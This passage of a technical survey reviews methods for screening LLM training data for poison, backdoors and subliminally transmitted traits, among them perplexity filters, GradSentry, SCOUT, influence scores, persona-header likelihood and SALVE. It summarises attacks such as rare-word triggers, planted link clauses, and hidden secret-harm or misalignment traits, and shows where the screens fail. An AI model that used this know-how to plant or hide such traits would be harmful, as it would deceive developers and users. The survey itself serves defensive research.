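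A defender can have the public model do the task itself instead of asking it for a verdict. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, compare each response with a reference model's own answer and treat a large discrepancy as suspicious. They then group the suspicious responses by wording, because poisoned responses with the same goal differ from one another either less or more than clean ones do. They tested the method on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, and found that the comparison worked with different reference models. The comparison suits tasks like these, where a good answer is fairly predictable, better than tasks like writing a story, where two clean answers may have almost nothing in common.

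### Measuring how improbable the text is

Perplexity turns a model's predictions into a single score. If the model assigns probability *p*ₜ to the *t*-th of *T* tokens, given those before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ)

A passage of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, has a perplexity of 4. Adding one token with a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to about 8.1. In a passage of 100 such tokens, the same addition raises it only to about 4.3, so a perplexity filter can miss a strange word in a long text.

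*BhashaGuard* (2026) applies this score to Hindi sentences, using GPT-2, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2 as separate detectors. Each detector flags sentences whose perplexity is above the 95th percentile for clean text. The defender therefore needs some clean text to set the threshold and should expect to flag about 5% of similar clean data.

Perplexity screening should easily catch the random gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, but natural wording is harder to detect. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) tested ONION, an older defence that deletes words whose presence makes a text less predictable. On a set of film reviews, it cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by rare words from 100% to 4.6%. When the trigger was a Biblical writing style, the rate fell only from 99.5% to 76.5%. ONION edits text instead of discarding examples, but like perplexity screening, it relies on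 how predictable the text is.

The advertising poison was more predictable than the clean text, the reverse of the expected pattern. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* reports that Gemma2-27B, a larger relative of the trained model, gave the poisoned responses an average perplexity of 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1. A filter that removed the least predictable text would have discarded clean examples first and raised the share of poison. Removing the most predictable text would not work in general either, because well-written clean text is also predictable.

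### The shape of an example's gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how an example would change a model instead of how the example is worded. For each example, it calculates the gradient of the model's last layer, which converts the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers, so *GradSentry* keeps only the first eighth of its rows and columns to save time.

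A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits such a table into simple patterns and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values, *σ*₁ to *σ*₁₆, and divides each by their sum to get shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆. The score is their normalised entropy:

*H* = −(Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ) / log 16

It is close to 0 when one pattern dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The example in the table has four singular values, so the divisor is log 4, or 1.386.

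| | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 8.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Shares | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| −*p* log *p* for each | 0.138, 0.150, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.347, 0.347, 0.347, 0.347 |
| Sum | 0.588 | 1.386 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Doubling every singular value would leave the shares and the score unchanged, so GradSentry measures the shape of the gradient and ignores its size.

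Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score high because these examples have to preserve the normal answer and also connect the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads the gradient over more patterns. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does. GradSentry looks for a low-scoring and a high-scoring peak in the distribution of scores and removes everything above the lowest point between them. If it can't find two clear peaks, it removes everything that scores above 0.7.

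The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found all the poison in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero in each. Recall stayed at 100% as the share of poison varied from 1% to 90%, and when an attacker who knew the method tried to dilute the signal.

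Judging by the published scores, 42% to 46% of the examples the filter removed from WebQA were clean, compared with about 5% or less for the other three datasets. When Zhao and colleagues ran the filter on the datasets without any poison, it removed 10.6% of WebQA, 0.6% of NQ, and 0.06% each of FreebaseQA and CoQA. If those rates held in a corpus of a million examples, 250 of them poisoned, the filter would discard between about 600 and 106,000 clean examples.

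Scoring each example takes 20 to 50 milliseconds on one of the high-end GPUs used in the tests, so a million examples would take roughly 6 to 14 hours. That is practical for fine-tuning data, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on pretraining.

#### Could the score be measuring length?

Answer length may be a simpler explanation for some of these results. The last layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model is trained to predict. If the loss covers only the answer, an answer of *n* tokens has at most *n* non-zero singular values, and its normalised entropy can't exceed log *n* / log 16. An answer of six tokens or fewer therefore can't score above 0.65, whatever it contains.

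Clean answers in question-answering datasets are often just a name or a short phrase. All four attacks added the same clause to them, inviting the reader to click a link for more information, so GradSentry may partly have separated longer answers from shorter ones. Comparing poisoned answers with clean ones of the same length would show how much of the effect remains. The 16 combinations also test only one malicious output, though they cover four triggers.

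#### Would it work with a different model?

In the main tests, the model that scored the data was also the one being trained. Zhao and colleagues repeated the scoring on FreebaseQA with six other language models, including Mistral, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and poison scored higher than clean data with all six. They did not filter data with one model and then train another on what was left.

The missing test might well succeed. GradSentry scores the data before training, so which examples it removes depends on the scoring model and the data, not on the model trained afterwards. If Mistral's scores exposed all the poison, a Llama model trained on the remaining data would be just as safe as a Mistral model. The threshold is a bigger worry, because the best value was about 0.70 for Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B but often about 0.80 for Pythia-6.9B. The fallback threshold of 0.7 could therefore discard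 many clean examples with some public models. The fallback matters most when poison is too rare to form a second peak.

### A temporary model trained on the suspect data

In SCOUT, Afane and colleagues also use a separate scoring model, but it isn't independent because they train it on part of the suspect data. This model, called the probe, is a small classifier trained on the same number of examples for each label. They use it to find triggers, discard it, and train the final model on the filtered data.

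SCOUT measures a word's influence in a text by removing the word and recording how far the probe's score for a chosen label falls. If the score for "psychologically healthy" is 3.0 with the word and 0.5 without it, the word's influence is 2.5. SCOUT averages this influence over all texts with that label that contain the word. It then removes every text with that label that contains a word whose average is unusually high. The procedure starts from the attacker's target label, which a black-box defender would have to guess or find by trying each label in turn.

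In one attack, a mental-health classifier learned to label people as psychologically healthy whenever their text mentioned an invented social media app. A public model would not have learned to connect the app with good health. The probe learns the connection from the poison, so it can expose a trigger that reads naturally. A defender who uses an independent public model hopes to avoid training a probe, although here the training added only 19% to 32% to the time of a normal fine-tuning run.

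The results were mixed. On the film reviews, when the trained model was MobileBERT, SCOUT cut the success rate of the rare-word backdoor from 100% to 7.6%. It cut the success rate of the Biblical-style backdoor, which has no single word whose removal would reveal it, only from 99.5% to 66.7%. The app attack's success rate fell from 100% to 24.7% on MobileBERT and to 44.2% on DistilBERT, another small model. These figures don't separate cases where the probe and the trained model share an architecture from cases where they differ, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

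### Estimating which examples cause a behaviour

Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. They typically compare the example's gradient with the gradient of that behaviour, much like the dot product *g*ᵢ · *G* in the argument about working poison. The defender therefore needs *G*, and can calculate it only after choosing which behaviour to look for.

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 instructions with subtly negative responses about Joe Biden to a public instruction dataset and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. They selected ten test questions about Biden from an existing collection and, at 100 points during training, measured how closely each training example's gradients matched those of the questions. An earlier method, LESS, averages these similarities. Their method, f-INE, measures how easily the similarities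 for training batches that include the example can be told apart from those for batches that don't. An example that matters a lot at only a few points in training can therefore receive a high score.

f-INE placed more than 60% of the biased instructions in its top-ranked 20% of the data. LESS managed 44%, and a random ranking would average 20%. One poisoned response was a short story about Biden's childhood that ended on a faintly sour note. f-INE gave it a score of 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, while LESS gave it 0.04.

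A defender who removed that top fifth would still leave up to 20 of the 50 biased instructions, which might be enough to affect a model. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models mention a chosen name, place, animal or year when they wrote a poem. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models in each model's most vulnerable configuration. The attacks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. f-INE also scores data with the model being trained, during a run on the poisoned data. Panda and colleagues did not test the ranking on another model.

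Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, also have to name the behaviours they are looking for when they screen data for training summarisers. They first fine-tune the summariser on the suspect data and find the examples with the most influence on its performance on 1,000 clean documents, which doesn't require naming a behaviour. They then check those examples for reversed sentiment, toxic language, false facts or demographic bias. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. However, they poisoned at least 2.5% of the data, far more than an attacker on the open web would need, and precision would fall if poison were rarer.

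A defender can use examples of the feared behaviour instead of test questions. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) starts from a small set of known unsafe examples and looks for training data that makes a model more likely to produce them. This can work better than a general judge. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of influence methods, reports that in one setting, removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS made the retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by WildGuard. But the defender still has to know what kind of harm to look for, and one who fears toxic answers won't write test questions about an invented brand.

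### Using one model's scores to protect another

A defender knows which model they are about to train, so they can choose a smaller model from the same family to do the scoring. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that influence scores from a substitute model were useful if it had the same kind of architecture as the target, even at a different size. The scores failed when the architectures differed, even if the substitute had learned to imitate the target's outputs. Scores from models that had not yet trained on the dataset were still somewhat informative, so a defender might be able to screen suspect data without first training on it.

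A difference in size alone seems to be a smaller obstacle. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. Datasets that were good or bad for a model with 57 million parameters were usually good or bad for one with 760 million, although the smaller model used 175 times less computing power. The match was weaker for a model with 40 million parameters on two of six tests. The researchers also used small models to choose training data for the largest one, and the benefit held up until the small model's computing power fell to about a quarter of the largest model's.

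These results are about whole datasets, but a screen has to rank single examples. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested influence scores for single examples only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the largest model's loss was 0.21 when the scores came from a model of that size, and 0.19 when they came from one a thousand times smaller. The small model's scores were almost as predictive as the large model's, but both correlations were weak.

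Paulo and colleagues tested the exchange on language models, using data that makes them misbehave. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one narrow subject can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When they trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, 45% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned, meaning a judge model rated them harmful. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence lowered this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%.

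They then used influence scores from one model to filter data for others, across the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families and a range of sizes. The scores carried over in part, but another model's scores never worked as well as the trained model's own. Scores from different models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful but differed on which mattered most. A screen that removes only the examples another model ranks highest could therefore miss those that do the most damage to the trained model. Even a perfect ranking would have had to remove nearly all the bad advice, since a random 5% of it produced about as much misalignment as the full set.

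Combining several scoring models may reduce the dependence on any one of them. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses three public models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, to find ordinary fine-tuning data that weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. It gives each model examples of safe and unsafe responses to harmful requests and records the main directions of the model's internal activity for each kind. To score a training example, it takes the share of each model's activity on that example that lies along the unsafe directions, subtracts the share along the safe ones, and averages the results over the three models.

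None of the four trained models was used to score the data. One of them, Gemma2-27B, was over three times the size of any scoring model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, it complied with 44.1% of the harmful requests in one test. Removing random examples before fine-tuning lowered that to 41.8%, the best earlier filter lowered it to 21.6%, and removing the examples with the highest DataShield scores lowered it to 16.1%. DataShield filtering also made the other three models much safer.

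Wu and colleagues used small public models to choose data for a larger, unrelated one, but to compute the scores they had to supply examples of the exact failure they wanted to prevent. The harmful effect of the Alpaca data was accidental, whereas an attacker who plants examples can choose a behaviour that the supplied safe and unsafe responses don't cover.

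## Finding traits that no single training example shows

Training data can pass a trait from one language model to another even if no example mentions or displays it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, later published in *Nature*. In one experiment, recounted in Scientific American, they made a "teacher" model like owls and had it continue sequences of integers. A "student" model trained on those sequences also began to name the owl as its favourite animal. A typical piece of such data, from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), is "845, 778, 982". A student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

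Developers often train models on the output of other models, a practice called distillation, so an attacker could supply data from a teacher model with a harmful trait. Cloud and colleagues passed on misaligned behaviour this way, as well as preferences for particular animals. Preference data consists of pairs of answers in which people or models have marked one as better. Someone can also choose ordinary pairs so that a model trained on them acquires a trait that none of the pairs appears to express.

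Reading the examples does not help much. A prompt about owls slightly changes how often the teacher writes certain numbers, but any one sequence could have come from a teacher without that prompt. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues found that language-model judges could not identify the trait. Models that saw hundreds or thousands of the examples in a single prompt could not identify it either, so reading one example at a time is not the only reason for the failure.

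Cloud and colleagues proved a result that partly explains the transfer. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) summarises it: if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. The student can therefore acquire a trait through many small steps.

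According to Nature Asia, the effect appears mainly when teacher and student are the same model, such as GPT-4.1, and the traits studied were simple. Researchers have also found it in some Qwen and Gemma models, but students do not always acquire the trait. More recent work reports transfer between models that differ in size, architecture or pretraining data. One poisoning attack of this kind survives defences that filter or rewrite the data.

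### Scoring text under two descriptions of its author

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses a public model to measure probabilities instead of asking it for a verdict. The model is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The method, persona-header likelihood evaluation, has three steps:

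1. The defender writes two short descriptions of an assistant, A and B. One might say that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user but never shows it, and the other that it simply answers messages.
2. The base model reads a description and a user's question, then calculates how probable the answer *x* would be as a continuation. It does this once with each description.
3. The defender takes the difference between the two logarithms and adds up the differences over many answers.

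For one answer, the score is

*Λ*(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | A) − log *P*(*x* | B)

If the answers are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their log probabilities add. Amram reports scores of +0.7 and +1.1 for two answers from an assistant with a secret wish to harm the user, and −1.4 and −0.5 for two from an assistant with a secret wish to befriend them. The signs of the totals, +1.8 and −1.9, match the assistant that wrote each pair. All four answers were sensible advice, and Amram could see no hidden intention in them.

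In the central test, Olmo 3 Instruct, a public assistant with 7 billion parameters, answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change. It answered either with no special prompt or with a hidden prompt that gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. Amram removed answers that contained suspicious words or that a model judge found harmful or odd. The table shows how well different scorers then distinguished the two sources using 30 answers.

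| Scorer | How it scored the answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base model | Probability under two descriptions | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 base model | Probability under two descriptions | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Probability under the exact prompts | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | Asked which prompt produced the answers | 0.48 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Asked which prompt produced the answers | 0.36 |

The Qwen base model comes from a different developer than Olmo, so its result is the closest test here of a transferred screen. The standard error was 0.07, so the size of the gap between the two base models is uncertain. In the reverse test, on answers from Qwen2.5 Instruct, the Olmo base model did about as well as the Qwen base model. Separating secret harm from secret friendship across model families was harder, with AUCs of 0.77 in one direction and 0.68 in the other.

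Qwen2.5 Instruct did worse than its own base model even though it had the exact prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble each other because they learn to predict similar text, while developers train their assistants in very different ways. For a defender using this method, a public base model is therefore a better choice than its chat version, unless the chat version is closely related to the model that wrote the data.

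When asked, Olmo 3 Instruct could not identify which answers it had written. But the probabilities it assigned to the answers under the real prompts separated the two sources perfectly.

The test does not show that the answers were dangerous as training data. Amram fine-tuned new copies of Olmo 3 Instruct on them, and the copies trained on the secret-harm answers were no more harmful than the control copies. The method still distinguished the two sets of copies by their writing, with an AUC of 0.94. As in some of the image tests, a screen can detect a real difference that has little effect on the trained model.

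### Adding up weak evidence

A single answer is poor evidence. In the secret-harm test, the AUC for one answer was 0.62. In a test of telling an owl-loving teacher from a train-loving one, the AUC was also 0.62 for a single number sequence, but it was 0.96 over 30 sequences.

Simple statistics predict almost exactly that improvement. If the scores from both sources follow bell curves of equal width, and *d* is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations, then

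AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to *d* = 0.43. Adding 30 independent scores multiplies the distance between the centres by 30 but the width of the curves only by √30, or about 5.5. The new *d* is 0.43 × 5.5 ≈ 2.4, which gives an AUC of 0.95.

The next table applies the same calculation to five of Amram's comparisons. Predictions are in brackets.

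| Comparison | 1 item | 10 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt, written answers | 0.62 | 0.80 (0.83) | 0.94 (0.95) |
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.62 | 0.84 (0.83) | 0.96 (0.95) |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.57 | 0.71 (0.71) | 0.84 (0.83) |
| Owls or no prompt, numbers | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.62) | 0.70 (0.71) |
| Owls or eagles, written answers | 0.54 | 0.70 (0.62) | 0.82 (0.71) |

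Four of the five fit well. The last improves faster than predicted, so the bell-curve assumption is not exact. Still, items barely better than guesses can add up to a useful signal.

#### What happens when most of the data is clean

In all these tests, every item in a batch came from the same source. A poisoned training set usually mixes poisoned and clean examples, and the clean ones dilute the signal. Amram did not test such mixtures, so the figures that follow are this reference's estimates.

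Suppose a share *p* of a batch is poisoned. The average score then moves only *p* times as far from the clean average, while the random variation stays about the same. For *n* examples, the separation is proportional to *p*√*n*. Matching a fully poisoned batch of 30 requires *p*√*n* = √30, or

*n* = 30 / *p*²

| Share poisoned | Examples needed | Poisoned examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 30 |
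| 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.025% | 480 million | 120,000 |

The last row has the same poison rate as 250 examples in a million. Summed over only a million examples, a signal of this strength would give an AUC of about 0.53. The AUC would reach 0.95 only if the attacker planted about 5,500 examples.

The estimate assumes that the scores are independent, that poisoned and clean scores vary equally, and that the defender knows the average clean score exactly. The last assumption is the least realistic. Amram found that summed scores often contain an offset that favours one description regardless of which source wrote the text. A larger batch doesn't remove this offset, because it grows in proportion to the number of examples, as the signal does. At 1% poison, the signal per example is only a hundredth of its full strength, so even a small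 error in the clean average could hide it. The defender could therefore need far more than 300,000 examples, or no number might be enough.

Amram could correct most of the offset by having the suspect model answer under each of the two prompts and calibrating the score on those answers. Calibrating on another model's answers, or on a different pair of descriptions, did not work. A black-box defender can't make this correction because they have only the data and can't get more answers from its source.

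The method is more promising for judging suppliers than for judging individual examples. If a contractor's entire delivery came from one tampered model, then *p* is close to 1 and a few dozen examples might be enough to expose the tampering. If the defender mixes that delivery into a large corpus before screening, the signal may disappear. Adding up scores can flag a suspicious batch but can't identify the examples responsible, so the defender would have to reject the whole batch or investigate it another way.

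### The defender has to guess the trait

Persona-header likelihood evaluation can compare only the descriptions the defender supplies. Amram tested a wider search with six candidates: no prompt, secret harm, secret friendship, a secret love of owls, an open love of owls and an open love of trains. The Olmo base model picked the right candidate 50% of the time when given ten answers and 56% when given thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. The search had to leave out a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant because the base model scored it as the best match for almost any assistant's writing.

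A vague description such as "the assistant has a hidden intention" does not avoid the problem, because it mostly detects whether the author had a prompt. A longer version of it distinguished secret-harm answers from no-prompt answers with an AUC of 0.95, as well as the specific description did. However, it also distinguished owl-loving answers from no-prompt answers with an AUC of 1.00, even though the owl prompt contained no hidden intention. When Amram compared the two prompted sources directly, the Olmo base model rated the owl-loving answers as more suggestive of a hidden intention than the secret-harm ones.

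This would cause many false alarms. Companies routinely prompt a model when they generate training data, such as to set the tone or format, and a screen built on the vague description could flag all of that data. Specifying that the intention is harmful or benevolent helped only a little. On Olmo's answers, it separated secret harm from secret friendship with an AUC of 0.56 or 0.61, depending on the wording.

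Weaker hidden prompts are also harder to detect. When Amram replaced the prompts about loving owls or trains with milder ones, such as a single sentence naming a favourite animal, the AUC on Olmo's written answers fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 over 30 answers. Part of the signal in written answers may be word choice. After Amram told the models not to mention their favourite animal, the base model could barely tell owl-loving models from eagle-loving ones by their written answers (0.56), but could still do so somewhat by their number sequences (0.70).

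All these traits came from prompts. Amram did not test traits that an attacker trains into the teacher. Those may be harder to find, since a recent audit of a model with a narrow, trained-in secret loyalty largely failed, even when the auditors generated text from its base model.

### Recovering the hidden prompt as readable text

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method meant to avoid the guessing. It searches for the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation) that best explains a dataset, and returns that prompt in words.

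The search is possible in principle because of an identifiability result. Suppose a model with system prompt *s*\* wrote answers *y* to questions *x*. For any other prompt *s*, the same model's average loss on those answers is

*L*(*s*) = average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

Hu, Koyejo and Potts prove that no prompt has a lower average loss than *s*\*, and that under mild conditions every other prompt has a higher loss. The difference between *L*(*s*) and *L*(*s*\*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only if they are identical.

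Suppose the real prompt makes a model continue a sequence with 7 60% of the time and with 3 the other 40%. The average loss under that prompt is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.673. On the same data, a prompt that gives 50% to each number has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives 70% to 7 and 30% to 3 has a loss of 0.696. A single 7 or 3 doesn't identify the real prompt, but over enough data the real prompt has the lowest average loss.

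The proof assumes unlimited data, no filtering, and answers sampled directly from the model's own probabilities. It also assumes that the model doing the search is the one that wrote the data, which a black-box defender cannot arrange. And it doesn't say how to find the best prompt among a practically endless number of them. SALVE finds an approximation:

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed, so the suspect data cannot alter it.
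2. It asks the model to state its system prompt. The model has only the tuned vectors in that position, and it often manages to put their content into words.
3. It builds the wording one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it generates 64 candidates, measures how well the model predicts 256 training examples with each one as its system prompt, and keeps the best four.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 10,000 number sequences for each of four favourite animals, and SALVE ran five times on each dataset. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. The best recovered prompt for the cat data began by describing an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". With the recovered prompts, the model named the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original prompts and 5% under its default prompt.

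An older method called LARGO, which also puts tuned vectors into words, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. Seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal. In one, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data and the scores of earlier attempts. It returned generic instructions for solving number puzzles, which fairly describe what the data looks like.

SALVE also recovered animals from data that had little effect on the student. Two Llama 3 models barely changed their preferences after ordinary fine-tuning on such data, but the preference appeared when the researchers changed which parts of the model they trained or lengthened its system prompt. A dataset that seems harmless under one training recipe may therefore be harmful under another, so SALVE's warning is worth taking seriously even when a test run finds nothing.

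#### Mixed data and other models

Dilution may be less of a problem for the defender than the estimate for persona headers suggests. Hu, Koyejo and Potts replaced part of each animal dataset with unrelated numbers. As the share of biased data rose, the animal began to appear in the recovered prompts at about the point where the student's preference began to change. If that holds more widely, diluting the data enough to hide the trait would also weaken the attack. But the test covered only one model and sets of 10,000 examples, and the result does not apply to backdoors such as the gibberish attack, which dilution barely weakens.

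SALVE's success depended heavily on how the teacher acquired its trait. The researchers also gave teachers a trait by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it writes. For these teachers, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, its candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected one that fitted the data better. There may be no short text that describes a steered teacher well, and the same could be true of a teacher with a trained-in trait.

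The test on preference data was closer to a real screen, because the model that ran SALVE did not have to be the one that selected the data. The researchers used a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000 ordinary ones so that the selected set carried either sycophancy or misalignment. They ran SALVE three times on each set with that model and with four unrelated ones. A language model read each recovered prompt and predicted five ways training might change behaviour, and a second model checked whether any prediction matched the real trait.

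For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that often led to a correct prediction. On randomly chosen pairs, the prompts were nearly always generic and the success rate was close to zero. This is good evidence that models that had no part in creating the data can detect traces of some hidden traits in it. For example, the misalignment prompt that Qwen2.5-7B recovered described a powerful being whose only purpose was to spread misery.

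The prompts also contained invented details, and one of the prompts for sycophancy mentioned being judgmental about carbohydrates. A defender who doesn't know the trait would have to decide which parts of three different prompts to believe. The published test did not measure how well people or models do that on data of unknown origin.

In each case, the researchers ran SALVE with a model that they also trained on the data. They did not test whether a warning from one model predicts harm to another. It probably would here, since the selected data changed the behaviour of all five models, but SALVE was not designed to show which models are at risk.

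### Whether an outside model can see the trait

Hadley and Gultepe give a reason to expect an independent model to fail. They asked whether the numbers from a biased teacher reflect learned associations or accidents of its parameters. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Another well-trained model could recognise that association, but not an accidental link that exists only in the teacher and closely related models.

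Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If learned associations transmitted the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers conclude that accidental structure plays an important part, but they tried only one kind of noise and do not regard the result as proof that such structure drives the effect in unaltered models.

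They also looked for the trait inside the original model, before training it on the data. They compared the model's average internal activity on 512 sequences from a steered teacher and 512 from an unbiased one, and found no trace of the animal. Average gradients pointed partly towards the vector used to steer the teacher, clearly in Gemma and more faintly in Llama. When the teacher got its trait from a prompt, gradients did not reveal the trait either.

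Even the positive result needed a list of candidate vectors, one for each animal. Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably not have identified the trait without having the right vector in advance. Their gradient test worked on steered teachers, where SALVE did poorly, but failed on prompted teachers, where SALVE was reliable. A defender doesn't know which kind of teacher wrote the data, so a clean result from only one of these methods is weak evidence that the data is clean.

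Amram's cross-family results do not necessarily contradict the idea of accidental structure. They concern written answers, which can differ in style in ways that any good language model can detect. The strong results on number sequences came from base models in the teacher's own family. The signal may have one part that many models can detect and another that only models closely related to the teacher can.

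#### Three ways a screen can be valid

Madl argues that the answer depends on where in the network the trait is carried. He distinguishes three claims that people might make for a score computed before training:

- A *predictive* score correlates with how much of the trait the student acquires.
- A *mechanistic* score measures something the transfer depends on, so changing that thing changes the transfer.
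- A *deployable* score has a fixed threshold with a known rate of missed cases, even for an unknown trait and possibly another model.

A score can be predictive without being mechanistic, and in that case it may fail as soon as conditions change. Madl demonstrates this with a score called coverage:

coverage = cos(*d*₀, *u*)

Here *d*₀ is the direction of the student's first training step on the data, and *u* is the direction the teacher's parameters moved when it acquired the trait. A high value means the data initially moves the student's parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's.

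Coverage predicts transfer very well in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The teacher learns the digits, and a student with the same starting parameters is trained only to copy some extra outputs of the teacher on random noise. The student learns to recognise digits without seeing any in training. Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between coverage and the student's accuracy was about 0.95, and coverage predicted transfer with an AUC of 0.997. For one new kind of noise, Madl had expected little transfer, but coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

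It fails in language models when the trait is a preference for a single word. Madl trained teachers to favour one word, then excluded that word from the student's loss so that the student never learned it directly. In Pythia-410M, the word's probability still rose from 0.007% to about 50%. This happened because the teacher had also made related words more likely, and a language model's output layer treats related words alike. If the hidden word is "seven", training that favours "six" and "eight" also makes "seven" more likely.

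Separately trained models end up with similar relations between words, so a student can acquire this trait without sharing the teacher's starting point. A student built on a different Pythia model acquired the trait as strongly as one that shared the teacher's starting point, although its coverage was 0.07 rather than 0.29. Madl compared the two kinds of student in eight settings, and a defender who took low coverage as a sign of safety would have been wrong in all of them.

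The results were different again for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Madl excluded words of agreement and correction from the loss, and students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. The network's internal layers carried most of the trait, and excluding related words as well hardly reduced it. Coverage was slightly positive but did not correspond to how much of the trait students acquired. Four kinds of audit failed to detect the behaviour in two model families. Unlike number sequences, the training prompts still contained factual claims, so the data was not wholly unrelated to the trait.

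Madl found no validated screen for any naturally occurring form of transfer he tested. A black-box defender could not compute coverage anyway, because it requires the teacher's parameters from before and after the teacher acquired the trait.

The word-preference result suggests a trade-off for attackers. A trait carried by structure that many models share can affect many targets, but an unrelated public model has a better chance of detecting it. That public model may be unable to detect a trait carried by quirks of one model family, though such a trait endangers only that family. As with influence scores, this favours screening with a model from the trained model's own family, although nobody has yet tested that choice directly for subliminal traits.

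### Discovering an unknown trait through trial runs

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method that looks for a trait without any description of it but requires training on the suspect data. STIFLE needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. It fine-tunes a separate copy of one model on each dataset and records how the parameters change. Coding, summarising and number sequences require different skills, so the parts of the changes that reflect those skills should vary between copies. A trait that is present in everything the teacher writes should appear in every copy's changes to about the same extent.

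STIFLE therefore favours consistent directions of change, even small ones. In simplified form, it divides the average change along a direction by the variance of that change across datasets. Suppose a useful skill has an average change of 5 and a variance of 4, while the trait has an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill would dominate a plain average, but after the division it scores 1.25 and the trait scores 100.

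Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with animal preferences and ten tasks. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and then removed it from the fine-tuned model. In every test they report, they found a removal strength that eliminated the preference and left performance on the task intact. To find out what the direction meant, they pushed the model much further along it, and the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. A defender who had not guessed the trait could look for it in such answers.

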